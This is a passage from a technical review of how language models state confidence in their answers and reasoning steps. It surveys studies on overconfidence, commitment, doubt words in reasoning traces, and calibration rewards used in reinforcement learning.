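The within-explanation AUROC measures how often the model gives a faulty step a lower confidence than a sound step in the same explanation. The pooled AUROC, which also compares steps from different explanations, is still useful for deciding which explanations to check first.

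The sample must also contain enough errors. With 280 right steps and 20 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.72. The true uncertainty is larger, because steps in the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole explanations instead of single steps when they compute the interval. They also need problems that are hard enough for the model under test, since a strong model makes few mistakes on GSM8K.

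Some of the material needed to test step confidences in reasoning models already exists. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* provides 347,496 traces divided into chunks, each labeled by GPT-5-nano. Anyone could ask a model for its confidence in those chunks. But a single chunk can contain several claims, because a program splits the traces at words that signal a change in the reasoning, such as a correction or a check. Someone would first have to divide the chunks further and check the labels by hand.

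## Why stated confidences cluster near certainty

High accuracy can't explain high stated confidence, because stated confidence stays high even when models are mostly wrong. This also makes it a poor estimate of accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports mean stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities on the same items. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, got 15.7% of the items right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.783. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 94%, the same as the average that Tanneru and colleagues found for three OpenAI models.

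Researchers have proposed three explanations for why stated confidences cluster near certainty: models copy the way people write about confidence, they state a number that fits the answer they have already committed to, and they treat their own fluent reasoning as evidence. More than one of these may be true. Nearly all the tests concern confidence in answers, so applying their results to individual steps is mostly inference.

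### Habits of writing numbers

Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models state high confidence because they imitate how people express it. With a plain prompt on GSM8K, the models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do. The researchers did not test this explanation.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared the confidences that models stated with percentages in human text. The models stated 95% most often, but that value is rare among the percentages in RACE, a large set of multiple-choice questions, so they are not simply repeating common percentages. The paper also examined phrases such as "X% sure" in Reddit conversations and concluded that models probably copy conversational exaggeration. Someone who writes "I'm 100% sure" in a forum is usually adding emphasis, not reporting a frequency.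 This explanation is plausible, but the similarity between the models' numbers and Reddit's is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Later training may strengthen the habit. Developers often train language models with reward models, which predict the replies that people will prefer. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with phrases expressing certainty, and gave negative scores to those expressing doubt. A model that has to give a number can't leave its confidence unstated, so training against hedging may push it toward 100%, the number that expresses the least doubt.

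The format of the question also strongly affects stated confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced uncertain cases and wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Gemma 4 31B got fewer than half of the answers right on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 it stated 100 more than 98% of the time. When the same model chose among ten labelled classes, its ratings varied enough to help predict its later behaviour, so the numeric scale had hidden differences that the model could express in another format.

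*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation to a small set of components inside the models that affect the stated number but respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing only the top ten components greatly improved calibration. This supports the idea that the models have a default high number. The paper studied only models already trained to follow instructions, not their earlier versions, so it doesn't show where the default came from.

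A default of this kind would probably affect steps too, since a prompt for step confidences asks for the same kind of percentage on every line. That would explain why a restated premise and a risky inference both get 100%. Asking for words or classes instead may not help, judging by the little evidence on confidence in parts of an answer. When Ishii and colleagues asked for confidence in separate facts, phrases distinguished right facts from wrong ones less well than numbers did, for all three models.

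### Standing by an answer

Kumaran's main question was what stated confidence measures. The experiment had two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Nothing in this phase mentioned a later choice. In the second, the model saw its answer again, with the reasoning trace if there was one, and decided whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the first-phase confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness:

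$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The study covered eight models, four of them reasoning models, and four datasets. Across all 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and scale, the average difference was +0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for confidence computed from token probabilities.

A positive difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. For example, if the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below 70%, stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly but would predict correctness less well because of the noise. To address this, Kumaran removed from each measure the part it shared with the other and tested what was left. The table gives medians over the four non-reasoning models and two datasets, with stated confidence on the ten-class scale.

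| What remains after removing the shared part | AUROC for the decision | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part specific to stated confidence still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but not whether the answer was right. Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the second question, a simple classifier on the activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Before the model had answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. The readiness to commit therefore forms largely after the model answers.

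Kumaran calls stated confidence a readout of commitment, but the results also fit a less striking explanation. In both phases, the model assesses an answer it can see. If it assesses answers poorly, the same assessment could determine both the stated confidence and the decision, and the part of that assessment unrelated to correctness would look like commitment. Kumaran grants that a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. Under either explanation, the stated confidence is better evidence of what the model will do than of whether it is right.

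The study explains weak discrimination better than it explains numbers near 100%, because AUROC depends only on order.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options to a question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the conversation presented the options as the model's own answers, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers obtained the confidence. When it presented them as the user's answers, the totals ranged from about 135% to 243%. The model could really have chosen at most one of the four, so labeling the answers as its own was enough to raise its confidence. But the totals were too high even for the user's answers, so the label explains only part of the excess.

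A confidence stated straight after a step is also a rating of the model's own text, so the same inflation is likely. If the commitment account applies here too, 95% beside step 3 mainly indicates that the model will build on that step. Neither study tested this, but one could let a model revise its chain and check whether its step confidences are better at predicting which steps it keeps than which steps are right.

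### Reasoning as its own evidence

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that reasoning could inflate confidence through what they call hypothesis lock-in. The model settles on a hypothesis in the first few words of a chain. Each later word depends on the text so far, so the chain tends to accumulate statements that agree with the hypothesis. If the model then bases its confidence on how consistent the chain is, its confidence rises as the chain gets longer, but its chance of being right remains the same as for its first guess.

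Their conclusion follows almost entirely from their assumptions, because they assume in the proof that stated confidence increases with consistency, which is the point at issue. They acknowledge that real models can revise a first guess. Kumaran likewise lists fluency as a cue that models might use, but leaves it for future work.

A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning and see how confidence changes. Hiremath and Hiremath did this, as did Podolak and Verma (2025) in *Read Your Own Mind*. The two studies' conclusions appear to conflict.

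| | Podolak and Verma | Hiremath and Hiremath |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model | Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model |
| Questions | 270, mostly factual recall and mathematics | 47, written to trap the model into common errors |
| How reasoning varied | Cut off at a token limit, or extended by adding "Wait," | Four instructions, from none to exploring several approaches |
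| Approximate range | 0 to 3,500 tokens | 0 to 2,048 tokens |
| Main measure | AUROC | ECE, and mean confidence minus accuracy |
| Stated conclusion | More reasoning improves confidence | More reasoning can cause overconfidence |

In Podolak and Verma's experiment, 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. The gain in AUROC did not depend on better answers. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%. Podolak and Verma call this better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, and they did not report ECE. The model was still overconfident. It stated about 95% confidence for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, its confidence averaged roughly 89%, which is 26 points too high.

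Hiremath and Hiremath report accuracy, ECE and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Adding the gap to accuracy gives mean confidence.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap, in points | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

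These figures do not show overconfidence growing with reasoning. Confidence rose by three points between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, but accuracy rose by almost 28, so the gap between them halved. The gap widened only between light and medium reasoning, where accuracy fell by about eight points. The paper reports 40 to 50 valid responses for each condition, so the standard error of that drop is about ten points, larger than the drop itself.

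The ECE column cannot be right as it stands. ECE averages the size of the gap in each bin, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|.$$

It must therefore be at least 0.245 with heavy reasoning, not 0.015. The sample is also selective. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and Hiremath and Hiremath point out that the model may have been more likely to omit a number when it was uncertain.

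The two sets of results can both be true once the claim of growing overconfidence is set aside. Reasoning can help a model give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones while leaving its numbers about 25 points too high on average. The models differed in how much they lowered their confidence. With heavy reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B must have averaged at least 94% confidence on its wrong answers, even if it gave 100% to every right one. DeepSeek-R1-32B averaged about 80%. The difference could come from the models or from the questions.

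It could also come from what the extra reasoning contained. Podolak and Verma extended the chain by adding "Wait,", which invites the model to reconsider, so they changed the chain's content as well as its length. In their example, the model first places Charles Babbage's birth in Cambridge and then, after a "Wait,", considers London. A second model, given only the reasoning, could reconstruct very similar confidences, so the stated number may be largely a summary of the alternatives raised in the text. If so, reasoning would lower misplaced confidence mainly by raising alternatives, and elaborating the first idea would do little.

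That would help explain why every step in the peaches example has 100% confidence. Each step is a single line with no alternative, so the text gives no reason for a lower number. A model might rate its steps better if it first looked for another reading of each one, but models weren't asked for step confidences in either study.

### Whether a usable signal lies behind the number

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek-R1-32B has no information about its uncertainty until it has reasoned. A low AUROC can't establish this, because a model may have information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study led by Kumaran, tested for such information by changing a model's internal state.

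The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They averaged the model's activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state, which they added or subtracted while the model answered 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

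The intervention clearly changed behaviour, but the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, not from anything the model stated. They also defined it as the margin between the best answer and the option to abstain. A direction built from that margin partly encodes abstention itself, so some of the effect is close to automatic. Kumaran's later study avoids this problem by deriving the direction from *stated* confidence, recorded before the model had any option to abstain, and removing the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 31B towards low confidence along this direction still made it abstain more often.

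The stated number is therefore connected to an internal state that affects what the model does, but that state doesn't necessarily reveal much about correctness. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-probability confidence, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Across the four non-reasoning models in Kumaran's later study, AUROCs for predicting correctness were 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for numeric stated confidence. So some models have usable information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, while others may have little.

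These studies did not look for a similar confidence signal after each step, so they do not establish that one exists. A multiple-choice answer is one token from a short list, which makes its probability easy to read, whereas a step is a whole sentence that the model could have worded in many ways.

### Doubt words in reasoning traces

Reasoning models express doubt about steps without being asked, in remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this *epistemic verbalization*, meaning putting uncertainty about the reasoning into words that later reasoning can use. These remarks differ from verbalized confidences only in form. They have no number, usually refer back to something already written, and appear only at some steps.

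Kim and colleagues distinguish self-corrections that follow a visible contradiction from those that begin with doubt alone. The second kind made up 22% to 35% of self-corrections in four reasoning models. GPT-5, acting as judge, found that the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases on average (range 15.8% to 37.3%). In one example of misplaced doubt, a model rechecks whether 2023 is 7 times 17 squared, which it is.

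A doubt word is thus a weaker warning than it sounds. If the 24.4% held generally, the reasoning that a "Wait" questions would be sound about three times in four, so a calibrated translation of the word into a stated confidence would be near 76%. Judging whether that is informative requires the error rate where the model expresses no doubt, which Kim and colleagues do not give. Their judge also assessed the whole path, not the step in doubt.

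Expressing doubt can improve the reasoning even when the doubt doesn't identify an error. Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two models whose solutions rarely contain doubts, cut them off at various points, and inserted a short remark of this kind. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. Resuming without the remark also led some to the right answer, but almost none when 90% of the original text was kept.

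In another experiment, models were trained on 800 of their own solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The instruction may have removed both the expressions of doubt and the checking that usually follows them, so the drop does not measure the effect of removing the words alone.

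Kim and colleagues' results with inserted doubts somewhat support the idea that a low confidence beside a step could lead the model to recheck it, though they inserted words, not percentages.

Doubt words in the trace also suggest why the steps in a finished explanation look so certain. A reasoning model has usually resolved these doubts by the time it writes the explanation, and it may leave them out. A step with three expressions of doubt in the trace can then appear as one sentence with a stated confidence of 100%.

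## Training models to state better confidences about their reasoning

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stating 100% confidence in an error doesn't lower the reward. Several groups have therefore added a term to the reward that scores the stated confidence. Most of them score it only against whether the final answer is right, which suits confidence in the answer much better than confidence in each step.

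### Making the true probability the best report

Penalizing a model by the distance between its stated confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, can teach it to exaggerate. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. With *p* = 0.7, this is 0.42 if the model states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1.

Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The expected penalty becomes the expected Brier score:

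$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is fixed once the model has chosen its answer. The first term has a minimum of 0, when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a penalty *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimize the expected penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

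$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second formula shows why the added term need not reduce accuracy. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated 0%, it would be perfectly calibrated but earn 0.

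Some strictly proper penalties lack this second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward at *q* = *p* is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This reward is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. The model would therefore earn a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

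*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* arrives at the same reward from the needs of readers. Imagine readers who each set a threshold *t* and see an answer only if its confidence is at least *t*. An answer that a reader sees earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a hidden answer earns 2*t* − 1. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

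$$\int_0^q (2y-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qy - q^2,$$

which equals $y - (q-y)^2$ because *y* is either 0 or 1. The paper had first tried putting a random threshold in each prompt, with larger penalties for errors at higher thresholds. The model's refusals barely responded to the threshold, so the researchers had it state a confidence instead.

### What the reward does for answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to guess. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated a confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA and six datasets it had not trained on, ranging from trivia to mathematics.

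| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets, accuracy | New datasets, AUROC | New datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

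The model in the second row appears to state 100% every time, since its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE equals its error rate. RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the new datasets, about half of the untrained model's calibration error remained. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward.

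RLCR did more to match the model's confidence to its overall accuracy than to help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant confidence of 62%. The average token probability of the answer, taken from the model trained with the correctness reward, had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence (0.72 against 0.69), although its ECE was 0.36.

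### Why trained confidences still bunch together

Wang and colleagues used the RLCR reward in the experiment that lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but not the overlap between its confidences for right and wrong answers. They trace this to how rarely models state low confidences before this training. They sampled ten responses per question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so it has little chance to reinforce low confidences, even where they would earn a higher reward.

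The mathematics makes this precise. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, and writes value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for $c_i$, let *J* be the average reward over all the values, and let $\eta_i$ be the logit of $c_i$, the internal score that determines $\pi_i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training pushes a model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely states, however good that value is. For example, if a model's answers are right half the time, and it states a confidence of 1.0 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%, the push towards 0.5 is about 0.0025. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.0625, about 25 times as strong.

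Wang and colleagues tested a trained model on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy differed by 39.1% between the sets, but its mean confidence differed by only 9.7%. Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they then sample equally from all the target values. The model learns the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

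Wang and colleagues report that this stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks. However, a model that could perfectly tell its right attempts from its wrong ones should state confidences of 1 and 0, and in the example the fine-tuning targets would teach it to state 0.8 and 0.3 instead.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bunching of stated confidences to the written number itself. The paper counts the usable thresholds, which are the different cut-offs a reader could use to separate trusted answers from doubtful ones. In the table below, DCPO is a method that rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and CREDO is the paper's own method.

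| Training of Qwen3-8B | Thresholds, mathematics | Thresholds, code | Accuracy of the most confident half, mathematics | Accuracy of the most confident half, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 16 | 71.2% | 57.2% |
| Correctness reward only | 21 | 17 | 92.7% | 79.7% |
| RLCR | 15 | 12 | 95.2% | 80.9% |
| DCPO | 22 | 10 | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| CREDO | 372 | 932 | 98.6% | 88.5% |

Calibration training did not spread out the stated confidences. With DCPO, half of the code answers had the same highest confidence, so no threshold could select a smaller group of the safest answers.

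CREDO does without a written number. The model reaches a slot at the end of its response, and software compares the probabilities of two reserved tokens there, one for high confidence and one for low:

$$c = \frac{\Pr(\text{high})}{\Pr(\text{high}) + \Pr(\text{low})}.$$

This value can change smoothly, so training can adjust it directly by regression instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. Under the definition used here, it is a token-probability confidence, not a verbalized one. Its many thresholds result from the design, so they are little evidence on their own that the finer distinctions carried information, but the more accurate selections show that they did.

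Some of that information was already present in models that state numbers. Fan and colleagues replaced each stated number with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised AUROC on mathematics without any retraining, from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR and from 0.775 to 0.864 for the model trained with only the correctness reward. ECE hardly changed in either case.

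Fine distinctions between high confidences would be especially useful for the steps of a long chain, but none of these experiments trained or tested confidences for individual steps.

### What a right or wrong answer can teach about steps

The simplest way to extend the reward to steps is to combine the step confidences into one score *C* and replace *q* with *C*. A model can then learn step confidences from final answers alone. But many sets of step confidences give the same *C*, and so earn the same reward for the same answer.

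If two steps have confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, the same as for 0.6 and 0.6. Both pairs receive a reward of 0.59 if the answer is right and −0.13 if it is wrong, so the reward doesn't favor the pair that gives the second step a lower confidence. The reward is also the same for (0.4, 0.9), which gives the lower confidence to the wrong step if the error is in the second. Every rule that ignores the order of the steps, including the minimum, treats (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) the same.

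The derivative shows how the reward responds to a single confidence:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial c_j} = 2\,(y - C)\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial c_j}.$$

When $C$ is the product of the step confidences, $\partial C/\partial c_j$ is the product of the other confidences, which is never negative. A wrong answer therefore pushes every step's confidence down, even for sound steps, and a right answer pushes them all up. When $C$ is the minimum, $\partial C/\partial c_j$ is 1 for the step with the lowest confidence and 0 for the rest. Only that step receives a signal, and the others can take any value above it.

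Using the minimum also makes the lowest step confidence represent the chance of a right answer, because the reward is highest when *C* equals that chance. In the earlier ten-step chain, the chance is 60%, so the model should write 60% beside at least one step, even though each step has only a 5% chance of introducing an error.

A model can still learn something about individual steps from outcome labels if the same kinds of step recur in different combinations. Suppose steps of kind A are right 90% of the time, steps of kind B are right 40% of the time, and errors are independent. If every explanation has one of each, 36% of explanations will be right, which is also what a confidence of 0.6 for both kinds would predict. If some explanations have two A steps and others have two B steps, 81% and 16% of them will be right. A confidence of 0.6 for every step would predict 36% in both cases, so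 only 0.9 and 0.4 fit all the data. How much a model learns this way depends on whether it can recognize the kinds and how often they appear separately in its training problems.

### Training the confidences in a written solution

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tests this weak form of supervision. Its method, Behavioral Calibration, has the model reason privately and then write a final solution in steps. Each step is enclosed in a tag with the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the step is correct and a short explanation of any doubt. The researchers don't score the private reasoning because correctness is ambiguous there. For example, a step that finds an earlier mistake is correct but makes a successful solution less likely.

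They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the product as the aggregation rule and once with the minimum. They used the Brier-based reward, with the combined score as the confidence. The main test was BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME competition.

The combined scores worked well for whole solutions. The model's AUROC rose from 0.715 before training to 0.883 with the product and 0.863 with the minimum, close to the 0.902 of a version trained to state a single answer confidence. The product was also better calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.220 for the minimum and 0.632 before training. Accuracy was 38% with either rule, slightly above the 36% from training on correctness alone.

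The researchers had GPT-5 judge each step separately. It had to accept a step with correct reasoning even if the step relied on an earlier error, which fits reading a step's confidence as conditional on the steps before it. The last column below gives the Brier score for assigning every step the same confidence, equal to the share of correct steps.

| Model | Steps right | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
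|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

Training on final answers clearly improved the step confidences, and using the minimum worked better than using the product. The last column shows that the gain was limited, since no model tested had a better Brier score than the constant and the version trained with the minimum only matched it. That version's AUROC is well above chance, so remapping its confidences using labelled steps should improve its Brier score.

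The AUROC pools steps from all the solutions, so it may partly measure how well the confidences identify wrong solutions, rather than wrong steps within them. This is more likely because, as the paper notes, confidences within a solution tend to be similar and wrong solutions often contain several errors. It may also be why the minimum did best. With the minimum, a doubtful solution needs at least one clearly low confidence, while with the product, slightly lower confidences on many steps are enough. The paper doesn't report the AUROC within solutions, which would settle the question.

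When GPT-5 labelled each step, it also saw the model's stated confidence and explanation for that step, and whether the final answer was right. If either swayed its judgement, the agreement between confidences and labels would look better than it is.

A related experiment examined the *critic*, a network that the reinforcement-learning algorithm trains to predict the final reward from the text so far. The critic is trained only on outcomes, not on judging individual steps. For whole solutions, it was better calibrated than any stated confidence, with a smoothed ECE of 0.061. Within a solution, its prediction dropped when the model identified a contradiction, rather than at the error that had caused it. This is correct for a confidence in the outcome, but a reader using it to find the error would look at the wrong step.

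The researchers also tested the version that gives a single confidence for its answer on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, after training it only on mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so some of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carried over to a new subject. They describe its calibration as comparable to that of much larger models. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its smoothed ECE was 0.459, so it remained very overconfident.

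### One confidence for the reasoning as a whole

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for two confidences at the end of a response. The reasoning confidence $c_r$ is for how truthfully and accurately the model has reasoned, and the answer confidence $c_a$ is for the answer. Their reward is RLCR's with a further penalty:

$$R = y - (c_a - y)^2 - \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

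The aim is for the model to be confident in an answer only when it also trusts the reasoning. Whether the reward encourages this depends on its best reports. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

$$c_r = \frac{p\lambda_{\text{pos}}}{p\lambda_{\text{pos}} + (1-p)\lambda_{\text{neg}}}\,c_a, \qquad c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \dfrac{p(1-p)\,\lambda_{\text{pos}}\lambda_{\text{neg}}}{p\lambda_{\text{pos}} + (1-p)\lambda_{\text{neg}}}}.$$

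With equal weights λ, these reduce to $c_r = p\,c_a$ and $c_a = p/(1 + \lambda p(1-p))$. Lee and Lee used weights of 0.4 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones.

| Chance of a right answer | Best $c_a$, both weights 1 | Best $c_r$, both weights 1 | Best $c_a$, actual weights | Best $c_r$, actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
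| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward is therefore no longer strictly proper, and it rewards understatement. With the actual weights, the answer confidence that maximises the reward is never more than about three percentage points too low, which matters little. The larger problem is that the reward-maximising reasoning confidence depends only on the chance that the answer is right. If a model assigns its answer a 100% chance of being right but detects a mistake in its reasoning, the reward is highest when the model states 100% for both. Readers would most need a low reasoning confidence in those cases.

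Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and also tested them on six datasets in other subjects, such as trivia and graduate-level science. They included Behavioral Calibration as a baseline. The table gives the averages over the six datasets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Qwen3-8B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
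| Correctness reward only | 47.58% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.24% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 47.04% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 51.35% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 46.02% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 50.99% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.27% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 51.61% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had the lowest ECE for both models and slightly higher accuracy than RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did not improve discrimination, which stayed close to chance. Behavioral Calibration did worse than RLCR on every calibration measure in this comparison, so calculating confidence in an answer from confidences in its smaller parts did not help on unfamiliar subjects.

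To test whether RL-ARC's gain came from matching confidences to individual answers, Lee and Lee shuffled its confidences at random among the questions. On mathematics, shuffling raised the ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, so most of the gain there came from a better overall distribution of confidences. On the other datasets, shuffling raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so the match with individual answers mattered more.

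ECE on the other datasets was 0.15 when the reward kept only the penalty for wrong answers, and 0.21 when it kept only the penalty for right answers. When either weight is zero, the best answer confidence is exactly *p*, so a built-in bias toward understatement cannot explain the 0.15. More likely, the model produces its two numbers in much the same way, so training that lowers one also lowers the other.

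Lee and Lee report that the calibration of reasoning confidence also improved, and more than with RLCR. However, a language model judged the reasoning by whether it supported the reference answer. Reasoning can support that answer and still contain a false step, so the result provides little information about errors within a chain.

### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A model can also learn to signal doubt at the moment it arises. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this with stating a confidence at the end of the reasoning. For the latter, they used the same reward as RLCR, on factual questions. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

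In the other version, they told the model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact, and gave it one of four rewards.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If the probability of a right answer is *p*, the average reward is 7*p* − 2 for a response without the marker and 3.5*p* for one with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%, which makes the marker a yes-or-no version of an outcome confidence. The reward includes a penalty for using the marker more than twice, but it doesn't depend on where the marker appears. A model gets the same reward for putting it beside a sound step as beside the faulty one, and the product and the minimum have the same problem.

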